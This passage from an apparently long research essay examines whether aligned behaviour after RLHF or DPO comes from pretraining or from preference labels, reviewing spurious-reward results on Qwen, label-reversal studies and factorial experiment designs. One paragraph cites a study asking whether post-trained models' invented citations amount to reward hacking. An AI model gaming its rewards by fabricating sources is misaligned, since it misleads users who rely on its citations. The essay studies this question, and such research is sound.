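Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer another explanation, that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly from the partial text. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, it completed none.

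They then generated long arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in the pretraining data. On these, correct rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. Shao and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Random rewards added 10.2 points on a 2024 mathematics competition, but none of the spurious or weak rewards added more than 4.5 points on the 2025 edition, whose questions were newer than the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends this idea, proposing that spurious rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

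Part of the gain may also have come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when given questions in the official chat template, which those models hadn't learned to use. Much of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about several reinforcement learning papers, including this one. They argue that if training has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a standard few-example prompt.

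*Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that its training problems don't appear among the listed sources of Qwen's data. That doesn't answer Wu and colleagues, whose evidence concerns leaked *test* problems.

#### Gains on problems that could not have leaked

Leaked tests don't seem to be the full explanation either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated word problems and two saved versions of OLMo 2 7B. One version came from the end of the main pretraining phase, and the other came from 5 billion tokens later, after training on a higher-quality mix that included task-focused data. The team trained both versions on the same responses with identical random rewards, and repeated this 16 times.

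Training on the earlier version's responses raised accuracy by an average of 0.6 points for the earlier version and 4.5 for the later one. Training on the later version's responses raised it by an average of 2.9 points for the earlier version and 13.7 for the later one. Both models had the same training data and rewards in each comparison, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

Nearly all of the 4.5-point average gain came from one lucky run out of 16, in which the later version went from 13.5% to 80.0%. The other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. Random rewards can therefore sometimes bring out a large hidden ability, but not reliably. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the unstable training that Wu and colleagues saw.

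Mao and colleagues also found two versions of OLMo 2 that each solved 3.5% of the problems. After training with *correct* rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other. A base model's initial performance is evidently a poor guide to how well it can perform after training.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, treats the cause of the Qwen gains as unsettled. But whether the cause was a habit of writing code, memorized answers or general mathematical strength, Qwen had it before the reinforcement learning began. Under all three explanations, then, the difference between Qwen and Llama comes from the starting model.

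None of them provides much evidence about alignment. A mathematics problem has one right answer, and a capable model may need only a little training to find it more often. In preference training, the signal has to carry information about what people want. A random reward couldn't provide that information, such as whether users in the panicking-user example would rather have the plan or the reassurance.

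### Which problems improve

If the starting model determines which changes are easy, different training runs from the same model should improve on the same problems. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) tested this on 18 trained models, most released by different groups using different algorithms and data. Eight started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Duan chose competition problems that the starting model solved at least once but in fewer than about one in ten attempts, and measured how much each trained model improved on each problem.

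Any single run is noisy, so Duan averaged the gains over several independent runs. Duan then used the agreement between two halves of the runs to estimate a *noise ceiling*, the highest correlation that any prediction made before training could have with this average. The ceiling was 0.89 for the first starting model and 0.90 for the second, so runs from the same starting model had a lot in common. But the correlation between the two models' average gains was only 0.25 on problems that both starting models could sometimes solve.

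A noise ceiling and a correlation between models aren't directly comparable. With a noise ceiling of 0.9, we would expect the averages from two separate sets of runs on the *same* model to correlate at about 0.8, the square of the ceiling. A correlation of 0.25 between different models is still far below that.

Individual runs agree much less than averages do. For pairs of runs from different groups, the typical correlation was 0.50 for the first starting model and 0.33 for the second. The shared part of the gains accounted for only 28% and 36% of the variation in a single run. Apart from a little sampling noise, the rest came from factors specific to the run, including its algorithm, data and chance events during training.

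A more serious problem with treating this as evidence about pretraining is that the two starting models share the same pretraining. DeepSeek made the first by fine-tuning the second on long worked solutions from its much larger R1 model, and this extra post-training seems to have changed which problems later training helped the model solve. The comparison has other differences too, since the models trained from the first could write answers about ten times as long. Duan's results are good evidence that the starting checkpoint matters, but they can't show how much of its influence comes from pretraining.

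The runs might also agree partly because they shared an objective, since nearly all of them rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. The study also didn't test the strong form, because Duan included only problems that the starting model could already solve occasionally. It therefore couldn't detect training that taught a model to solve a problem it had never solved before.

One result counts against a simple version of the strong form. If training just made existing successes more frequent, we might expect the biggest gains on problems that the starting model came closest to solving reliably. But the starting model's success rate correlated with the gains at only 0.19 and 0.29. Even Duan's best predictions before training explained only 30% and 24% of the variation that was predictable in principle.

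### Different recipes on the same base model

The strongest challenge to the pretraining explanation would be a single base model that behaves very differently after different kinds of post-training. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Two are Meta's Instruct model and DeepSeek's R1-Distill, which was trained on R1's worked solutions. The other two come from the Tülu 3 project, one after DPO and one after a further stage of reinforcement learning with automatic checkers.

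In each trial, one model replied to a forum post and a second model replied to the first. The researchers used a list of phrases such as "perhaps" and "it seems" to count how often the second model hedged. The table gives the percentage of the second model's replies that contained hedging.

| First reply written by | Meta Instruct | Tülu 3 DPO | Tülu 3 RL | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Instruct | 40 | 28 | 29 | 20 |
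| Tülu 3 DPO | 34 | 21 | 21 | 16 |
| Tülu 3 RL | 35 | 24 | 23 | 16 |
| R1-Distill | 40 | 20 | 22 | 34 |

The main result, in the last column, is that R1-Distill hedged in 34% of its replies to another copy of itself but in only 16% of its replies to a Tülu model. This gap of about 18 points was larger than any hedging gap that Zhang and colleagues found between four models from different families. Changing the partner's post-training while keeping the base model fixed therefore affected R1-Distill's hedging more than changing a model's family affected hedging in their comparison.

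The table also shows that when all four versions were replying to Meta's model, their hedging rates ranged from 20% to 40%. All four had the same pretraining, so post-training must have caused this spread. Post-training can therefore produce different results from the same base model.

Each recipe combines an algorithm with its own data and output format, so the choice of algorithm may not have caused the spread. Most of the variety among the recipes came from R1-Distill, which differs from the others in all three. The two Tülu models, which share most of their training, were never more than two points apart. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much conversational style varied within groups of three models. A group with R1-Distill and two other versions of Llama scored 0.251, compared with 0.034 for three models from different families. When they replaced R1-Distill with the second Tülu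 model, the Llama group's score fell to 0.005.

The claim in the paper's title also depends on the measure. When each model replied to the original post on its own, hedging varied by up to 19.5 points across recipes under the stricter scoring, and by up to 23.4 points across families. The families differ in post-training as well as pretraining, so the second figure doesn't measure the effect of pretraining alone. Counting phrases is also a crude way to detect hedging, and the counts agreed only moderately well with an AI judge on the Llama replies.

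A defender of the strong form could accept all of this. Llama's base model can write both cautious and confident replies, so each recipe may have selected a different existing style. But then the strong form no longer implies that post-training matters little, because two developers could select different behaviour from the same base model and end up with assistants that users would find quite different.

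Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a more general change. They collected the responses of about 208,000 people in psychological experiments, with tasks such as judging whether "bunkpunk" is a real word, and measured how much probability different models gave to those responses. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted the responses better than its post-trained counterpart did, and this held for the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families.

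The effects were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But the gap has grown with newer versions of Qwen, from 0.02 for instruction-tuned Qwen2 models to 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Post-trained models also give less varied answers, but Binz and colleagues found that this couldn't fully explain the difference.

This result is compatible with the view that an assistant is a character drawn from human text, because a particular character needn't resemble the average person. Someone unusually careful and knowledgeable would also be bad at predicting how most people respond, especially on reasoning tasks where people often make mistakes. Becoming less human-like in this sense may be part of becoming a better assistant, so the result isn't evidence that post-training makes models less aligned with human values.

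It does show that post-training changes more than tone, and the direction of the change depends on the training data. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in some of the same experiments. On experiments outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's responses *better* than the model it started from, by 0.28 standard deviations.

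## What agreement between algorithms says about the source of alignment

The base model has a large influence on how a model behaves after post-training, but the similarity between RLHF and DPO provides very little evidence of that influence. The two algorithms should produce similar models whether the good behaviour came from pretraining or from the preference labels.

### The argument step by step

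1. Given the same reference policy, preferences and $\beta$, ideal RLHF and ideal DPO have the same optimal policy.
2. That holds for good and bad reference policies, and for good and bad preferences.
3. If both runs get close to the optimum, they will therefore agree when the good behaviour comes from the reference policy, and they will also agree when it comes from the preferences.
4. An observation favors one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under that hypothesis.
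5. So agreement between RLHF and DPO doesn't, on its own, favor the view that pretraining is the source.

The usual way to express the fourth step is a likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{the reference policy is the source})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{the preferences are the source})}$$

By Bayes' rule, we multiply our prior odds that the reference policy is the source of alignment, rather than the preferences, by the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ to get our new odds. Suppose, for illustration, that two runs would get similar scores 90% of the time if the reference policy were the source and 85% of the time if the preferences were. Then $\Lambda$ is 1.06, and someone who began at 50% on the reference policy should move to about 51% after seeing similar scores.

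I expect the real ratio to be a little above one, as in this illustration. If the labels contain almost no information, the optimum is the reference policy. Every run starts there, so even badly tuned algorithms will agree. If the optimum is far from the reference policy, each run has to change the model a lot and may stop at a different point. Ivison and colleagues' safety scores fit this pattern, since DPO and PPO diverged only on the dataset that changed the model a lot. But comparing a trained model with its starting point already shows whether training changed it much, and the agreement between algorithms then adds little information.

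### The same agreement from different sources

The table shows this for the three-response example, with $\beta = 1$ throughout. A is the plan, B is the reassurance and C is the brush-off.

| Case | Reference (A, B, C) | Rewards (A, B, C) | RLHF and DPO both reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.47, 0.43, 0.10 |
| Reversed preferences | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.05, 0.36, 0.59 |
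| Worse reference | 0.02, 0.50, 0.48 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.07, 0.68, 0.24 |
| Good reference, indifferent labelers | 0.47, 0.43, 0.10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.47, 0.43, 0.10 |

When the preferences are reversed, labelers choose B over A 73% of the time, and C over B equally often. DPO fits those frequencies by dividing the reference odds of A against B, and of B against C, by 2.72. Only probabilities of 0.05, 0.36 and 0.59 for A, B and C give the resulting odds. These probabilities also maximize the reversed reward minus the KL penalty. Models trained with either algorithm now dismiss the panicking user most of the time, and the two algorithms agree as closely as they did before the reversal.

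In the worse-reference case, the labelers are as sensible as in the original case, and the algorithms again agree. Training nearly quadruples the probability of the plan and halves that of the brush-off, but the user still gets a plan only 7% of the time.

A user could not tell the model in the first row from the one in the last. The labels corrected the reference policy's preference for the brush-off over the plan in the first row, but had no effect in the last. A researcher who saw only the trained models and how closely RLHF matched DPO could not tell which case they were looking at.

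### Splitting the log-odds into two terms

The formula for the shared optimum separates the two influences exactly. For any two responses $a$ and $b$,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}}_{\text{reference term}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{\beta}\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)}_{\text{reward term}}$$

Here are the terms for the plan against the brush-off:

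| Case | Reference term | Reward term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.41 | +2.00 | +1.59 |
| Reversed preferences | −0.41 | −2.00 | −2.41 |
| Worse reference | −3.18 | +2.00 | −1.18 |
| Good reference, indifferent labelers | +1.59 | 0.00 | +1.59 |

Agreement between algorithms tells us that they reached the same total. It doesn't tell us how the total divides.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain why reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied. If two responses earn equal rewards, the reward term is zero whatever $\beta$ is, so the response that the reference rarely gave stays rare. The paper concludes that the objective itself causes the loss of variety "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". A shared objective can therefore explain the faults that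 algorithms have in common as well as their common strengths.

Their remedy is to raise the reward of good responses that the reference seldom gives. In the worse-reference case, the plan would need a reward 3.2 points higher than the reassurance's, instead of one point higher, to become equally likely. So a poor reference policy doesn't determine the outcome, provided it gives the good response some probability and the developer is willing to raise that response's reward enough.

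We can calculate a similar split for real models. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) subtracts a base model's log-probabilities from those of its fine-tuned version and adds the difference to a base model of another size. For example, it adds the change between Llama 2 7B and its chat version to Llama 2 70B. In one illustration, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model answers with a place, as it should, but gives the wrong city. The large base model has learned the right city but tends to answer with the year. The combination gives the right city.

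Across three model families, combining a small model's fine-tuning with a large base model recovered nearly 70% of the large fine-tuned model's advantage in factual accuracy. Using a large model's fine-tuning change mostly improved helpfulness instead. This suggests that factual knowledge depends mainly on pretraining and helpfulness more on fine-tuning. However, the large model's fine-tuning change came from training a large base model, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning.

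Mitchell and colleagues point out that any fine-tuned model can be written as a base model plus a change, even one trained without a reward. Subtracting the base model isolates that change, which shows what became more likely but not whether post-training taught the model something new or made an existing character more common.

### Where the explanations overlap

I think the shared-objective and pretraining explanations are compatible, because the shared optimum contains the reference policy. The first explains why the algorithms agree, and the second explains why the model behaves well. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* helpfully distinguishes choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A developer can choose a target that doesn't capture what people want, or choose a good one and approximate it badly. Agreement between algorithms is some evidence that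 they approximated their target well, but it doesn't tell us whether the target is good, or whether the reference policy or the reward made it so.

Even with this overlap, we can't infer from the algorithms' agreement that alignment comes from pretraining. The overlap means pretraining might account for much of a model's alignment, which we already knew, but agreement doesn't help us estimate how much.

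Even a large reference term wouldn't be due entirely to pretraining, because the reference policy has usually been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). We can split the term into the base model's log-odds and the change made by SFT, which can be large. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Llama 3 3B base model on two public datasets and measured its stance on political and moral questions. On immigration, training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 points. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised it by only one point and support for immigration by 15.

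The datasets lean the same way. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues sampled the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals, which they trace to GPT-3.5, the model that wrote them. Some of this reference policy's caution about immigration therefore came from another company's post-training.

In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly concludes that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team warns that this may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini. It is harder to tell how much comes from pretraining and how much from SFT. In a follow-up post, Google DeepMind reports that removing examples of an unwanted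 trait from the SFT data often fails to remove the trait. The trait may have come from pretraining, or the remaining examples may still teach it indirectly.

### Agreement that the shared objective does not predict

Some other kinds of agreement do favor the starting model, because the shared objective gives no reason to expect them.

DPO, SimPO and ORPO have different optima but get similar scores after careful tuning. We would expect this if the starting model determines which changes are easy. But the methods also learned from the same preference pairs, usually in small steps, so their agreement only modestly favors the pretraining explanation. Models can also agree in ways that have little to do with their base model's habits. Binz and colleagues found the same loss of human-likeness in instruction-tuned, reasoning and vision models, so these models share a move away from the starting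 point.

Agreement across different preference data is stronger evidence for the pretraining explanation. According to the formula, changing the rewards should change the result. If it doesn't, the reference term must be large compared with the differences in reward. This interpretation applies to the shared part of the gains in Duan's mathematics runs, at least where the training data differed.

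However, different datasets may contain much the same preferences. Bhatia and colleagues compared the stances of chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used preference datasets, and found that the responses in most pairs took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in style. A model trained on either dataset should keep its earlier stance on an issue such as abortion, since neither dataset rewards a change.

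Random rewards are an even clearer case, because if every answer earns a reward of one with probability one half, all answers have the same expected reward. The optimum is then the reference policy, so an ideal algorithm would learn nothing. Qwen's gains in mathematics with random rewards therefore depended on its starting model and on some feature of the algorithm that the ideal objective leaves out.

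### Experiments with different predictions

To find the source of good behaviour, we have to change one possible source and see whether the behaviour changes. In the table, "the pretraining explanation" is the claim that good behaviour is the base model's default and post-training adds little. This is the version that agreement between algorithms is supposed to support.

| Experiment | Prediction if the shared objective holds | Prediction if good behaviour is the base model's default |
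|---|---|---|
| Reverse the preferences | Both algorithms reach the reversed optimum and still agree | Most of the good behaviour survives |
| Cross base model, data and algorithm | Base model and data both matter, and the algorithm hardly does | The base model matters far more than the data or the algorithm |
| Vary $\beta$ | Log-odds change in proportion to $1/\beta$, equally for both algorithms | Behaviour changes little |
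| Remove the KL term | Long runs can leave the reference and come apart | Models stay alike and keep the base model's behaviour |
| Use random rewards | The policy stays at the reference | The base model's common habits may grow stronger, differently for each base model |

Someone who claims only that post-training selects among a base model's characters could accept a reversed result, but that result would still show that the preferences determined which character was selected.

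### Reversing the labels

Bhatia and colleagues ran an experiment close to the reversal experiment. They had a large model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They labeled the supportive answer as preferred in one version of the dataset and the opposing answer as preferred in the other. They then trained the same fine-tuned models on each version with PPO, DPO and SimPO. The table shows how many percentage points the favored stance gained in Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat.

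| Topic | Stance the labels favor | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion | Opposition | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | Opposition | +8 | +46 | +2 |

DPO followed the labels whether they favoured support or opposition, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training adds little. Bhatia and colleagues write that DPO moves only partway when the labels oppose the stance learned in SFT. This holds for immigration, but on abortion DPO moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support.

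The same study shows how agreement between algorithms can mislead. On ordinary preference data, all three algorithms mostly left the model's stances where SFT had put them, although SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points. Preference training could change the model's values when the data had clearer contrasts, but a reader who saw only the first results might have concluded that it can't.

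PPO's lower learning rate may explain why it followed neither set of labels, which would otherwise count against the shared-objective explanation. The rate was 20 times higher for DPO, so the PPO runs may have stopped long before reaching their optimum. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the failure to the KL penalty. That seems less likely, because DPO's optimum includes the same penalty, and they used a smaller $\beta$ for PPO (0.05, compared with 0.1), which should have let it move further for the same rewards. With another starting model, PPO did move further than DPO, raising opposition to climate action by 42 points compared with DPO's 11.

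A cleaner version would run each algorithm until its policy stopped changing. It would also include some labels favoring each response in a pair, because DPO has no finite optimum when every label for a pair favors the same response.

### Crossing the base model with the data and the algorithm

Reversing the labels changes only one source, while a factorial experiment changes several and trains a model for every combination. The invented numbers below give the percentage of answers that contain a useful plan in two imaginary worlds.

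| Base model | Labels | World 1: DPO | World 1: PPO | World 2: DPO | World 2: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Original | 80 | 82 | 80 | 82 |
| First | Reversed | 30 | 32 | 74 | 76 |
| Second | Original | 60 | 62 | 36 | 38 |
| Second | Reversed | 30 | 32 | 30 | 32 |

A factor's main effect is the average difference it makes across all combinations of the other factors. In World 1, the main effect is 40 points for the labels and 10 for the base model. In World 2, it is 6 points for the labels and 44 for the base model. The algorithm's main effect is 2 points in both worlds. A study that used one base model and one set of labels would measure only the top row, which is the same in both worlds.

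World 1 also has an interaction, meaning the effect of the labels depends on the base model. Reversing the labels lowers the first base model's score by 50 points and the second's by only 30, so no single number describes the labels' effect. In World 2, it lowers both scores by 6 points.

Interactions in percentages should be interpreted carefully, because the shared optimum can produce them even though its two terms add. In the three-response example, reversing the rewards lowers the plan's probability by 42 points with the original reference and by only 7 with the worse one, but the log-odds of the plan against the brush-off fall by exactly 4 in both cases. Researchers should therefore test for interactions in log-odds as well. One standard method is to fit models with and without an interaction term and compare them with a likelihood-ratio test, as *On Representational and Functional Alignment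 of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) does for base models and datasets. If ideal RLHF and DPO describe the runs well, the log-odds test should find no interaction between reference and reward.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran a two-by-two experiment on cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in a question. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. The two models had shown opposite biases after their original fine-tuning. For example, on one test of whether beliefs distort logical judgments, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50. Across 32 biases, models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other groups had fine-tuned gave the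 same result.

This is good evidence that the starting model matters more than the instruction data for these biases. But OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining data, and the experiment didn't vary the preference-training algorithm. To isolate the effect of pretraining data, one would want two base models that differ only in selected documents. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make them with fairly little compute, which is to go back to a saved checkpoint, edit the documents that seem relevant to a behaviour, and repeat that part of pretraining. Tice and colleagues' experiment with documents about aligned and misaligned AI is similar but larger, and adding reversed preference labels to it would give most of the table above.

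Real interactions between training stages can be hard to detect. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reproduced a method that trains a model on documents about its intended values before alignment fine-tuning. The clearest evidence for the method would be an effect that appears only when the two stages are combined. But in three of the six models tested, one of the intended attitudes was stronger without the fine-tuning, and the effects were small and varied a lot between models.

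A large interaction between post-training and the prompt can also have more than one possible cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared base and post-trained models on questions with and without a request for citations. The request raised the rate of invented citations by 47.8 points more in post-trained models than in base models. Rewards for answers that look well sourced could explain this, but so could ordinary instruction-following. Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward is responsible would require changing it during training.

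### Changing the penalty or randomizing the reward

We can measure both terms by varying $\beta$. At the shared optimum, plotting the log-odds of two responses against $1/\beta$ gives a straight line whose intercept is the reference term and whose slope is the difference in reward. For the plan against the reassurance, the intercept is −0.92 and the slope is 1. RLHF and DPO should produce the same line, and checking whether they do is a much stricter test than comparing their scores at one value of $\beta$.

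Bhatia and colleagues tried several values of $\beta$. PPO moved further from the reference when $\beta$ was smaller, as the formula predicts, but they report that DPO stayed closer. The formula needn't apply to those runs, because they used one-sided labels and a fixed training length. Still, the result suggests that $\beta$ may not have the same effect in two real training programs.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small $\beta$ also causes a problem when a network can't represent the optimum, because it pushes the network towards repeating only a few correct answers. The line should therefore be most reliable at moderate values of $\beta$, where both terms have a visible effect.

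Removing the KL term from RLHF may not show whether the reference policy matters if the training run is short, because the model may stay near the reference anyway. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. Researchers would therefore need to keep training and track the divergence. If the model moved far from the reference and still behaved well, that would be evidence that its good behaviour didn't depend on being held near the reference.

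The random-reward test has to randomize differently for each algorithm. Reinforcement learning can draw a new reward every time, while DPO needs coin-flip labels, with enough repeated comparisons that the network can't memorize the labels. The test should use several base models and questions that none of them has seen, because the Qwen results depended heavily on both. It should measure honesty or refusal as well as mathematics.

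### How these experiments can mislead

Running every combination on a large model would be extremely expensive, so researchers take shortcuts. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) examine the assumptions behind these shortcuts in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*.

The easiest way to compare algorithms is to use models that companies have already released, but this threatens *internal validity*, the extent to which a difference reflects a real causal effect. Newer models tend to have both newer training methods and training data better suited to the benchmarks, so a higher score may not come from the method. The comparison is fair only if models trained with different methods don't otherwise differ systematically, and released models alone can't show that. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) makes a similar point about public pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, and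 recommends holding the base model and data fixed while varying SFT and reward optimization separately. A controlled experiment can have the same weakness if the algorithms use very different learning rates, as they did in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment.

Another shortcut is to train small models and assume that large ones behave the same way. König and colleagues call this a question of *external validity*, and point out that more small experiments can't settle it, so somebody has to check at the larger size. If an ability appears only above a certain size, we can't learn where it comes from by studying smaller models.

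Researchers may also fine-tune a finished model on the documents in question instead of changing pretraining. That threatens *construct validity*, because the experiment may not measure the effect of pretraining. In privacy research, for instance, fine-tuning repeats the same documents many times, whereas a document often appears only once in pretraining and the model soon forgets it. Fine-tuning experiments therefore tend to overstate how much private text from pretraining a model would reveal. They could overstate the influence of documents about good behaviour in the same way.

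Almost every design here has a problem with *statistical validity* (whether there is enough data for a reliable estimate), because each cell of a factorial table needs several runs. Pooling results from many model families makes the average more precise, but the average may not describe any of them. If random rewards help Qwen and do nothing for Llama, the mean effect is a poor prediction for both.
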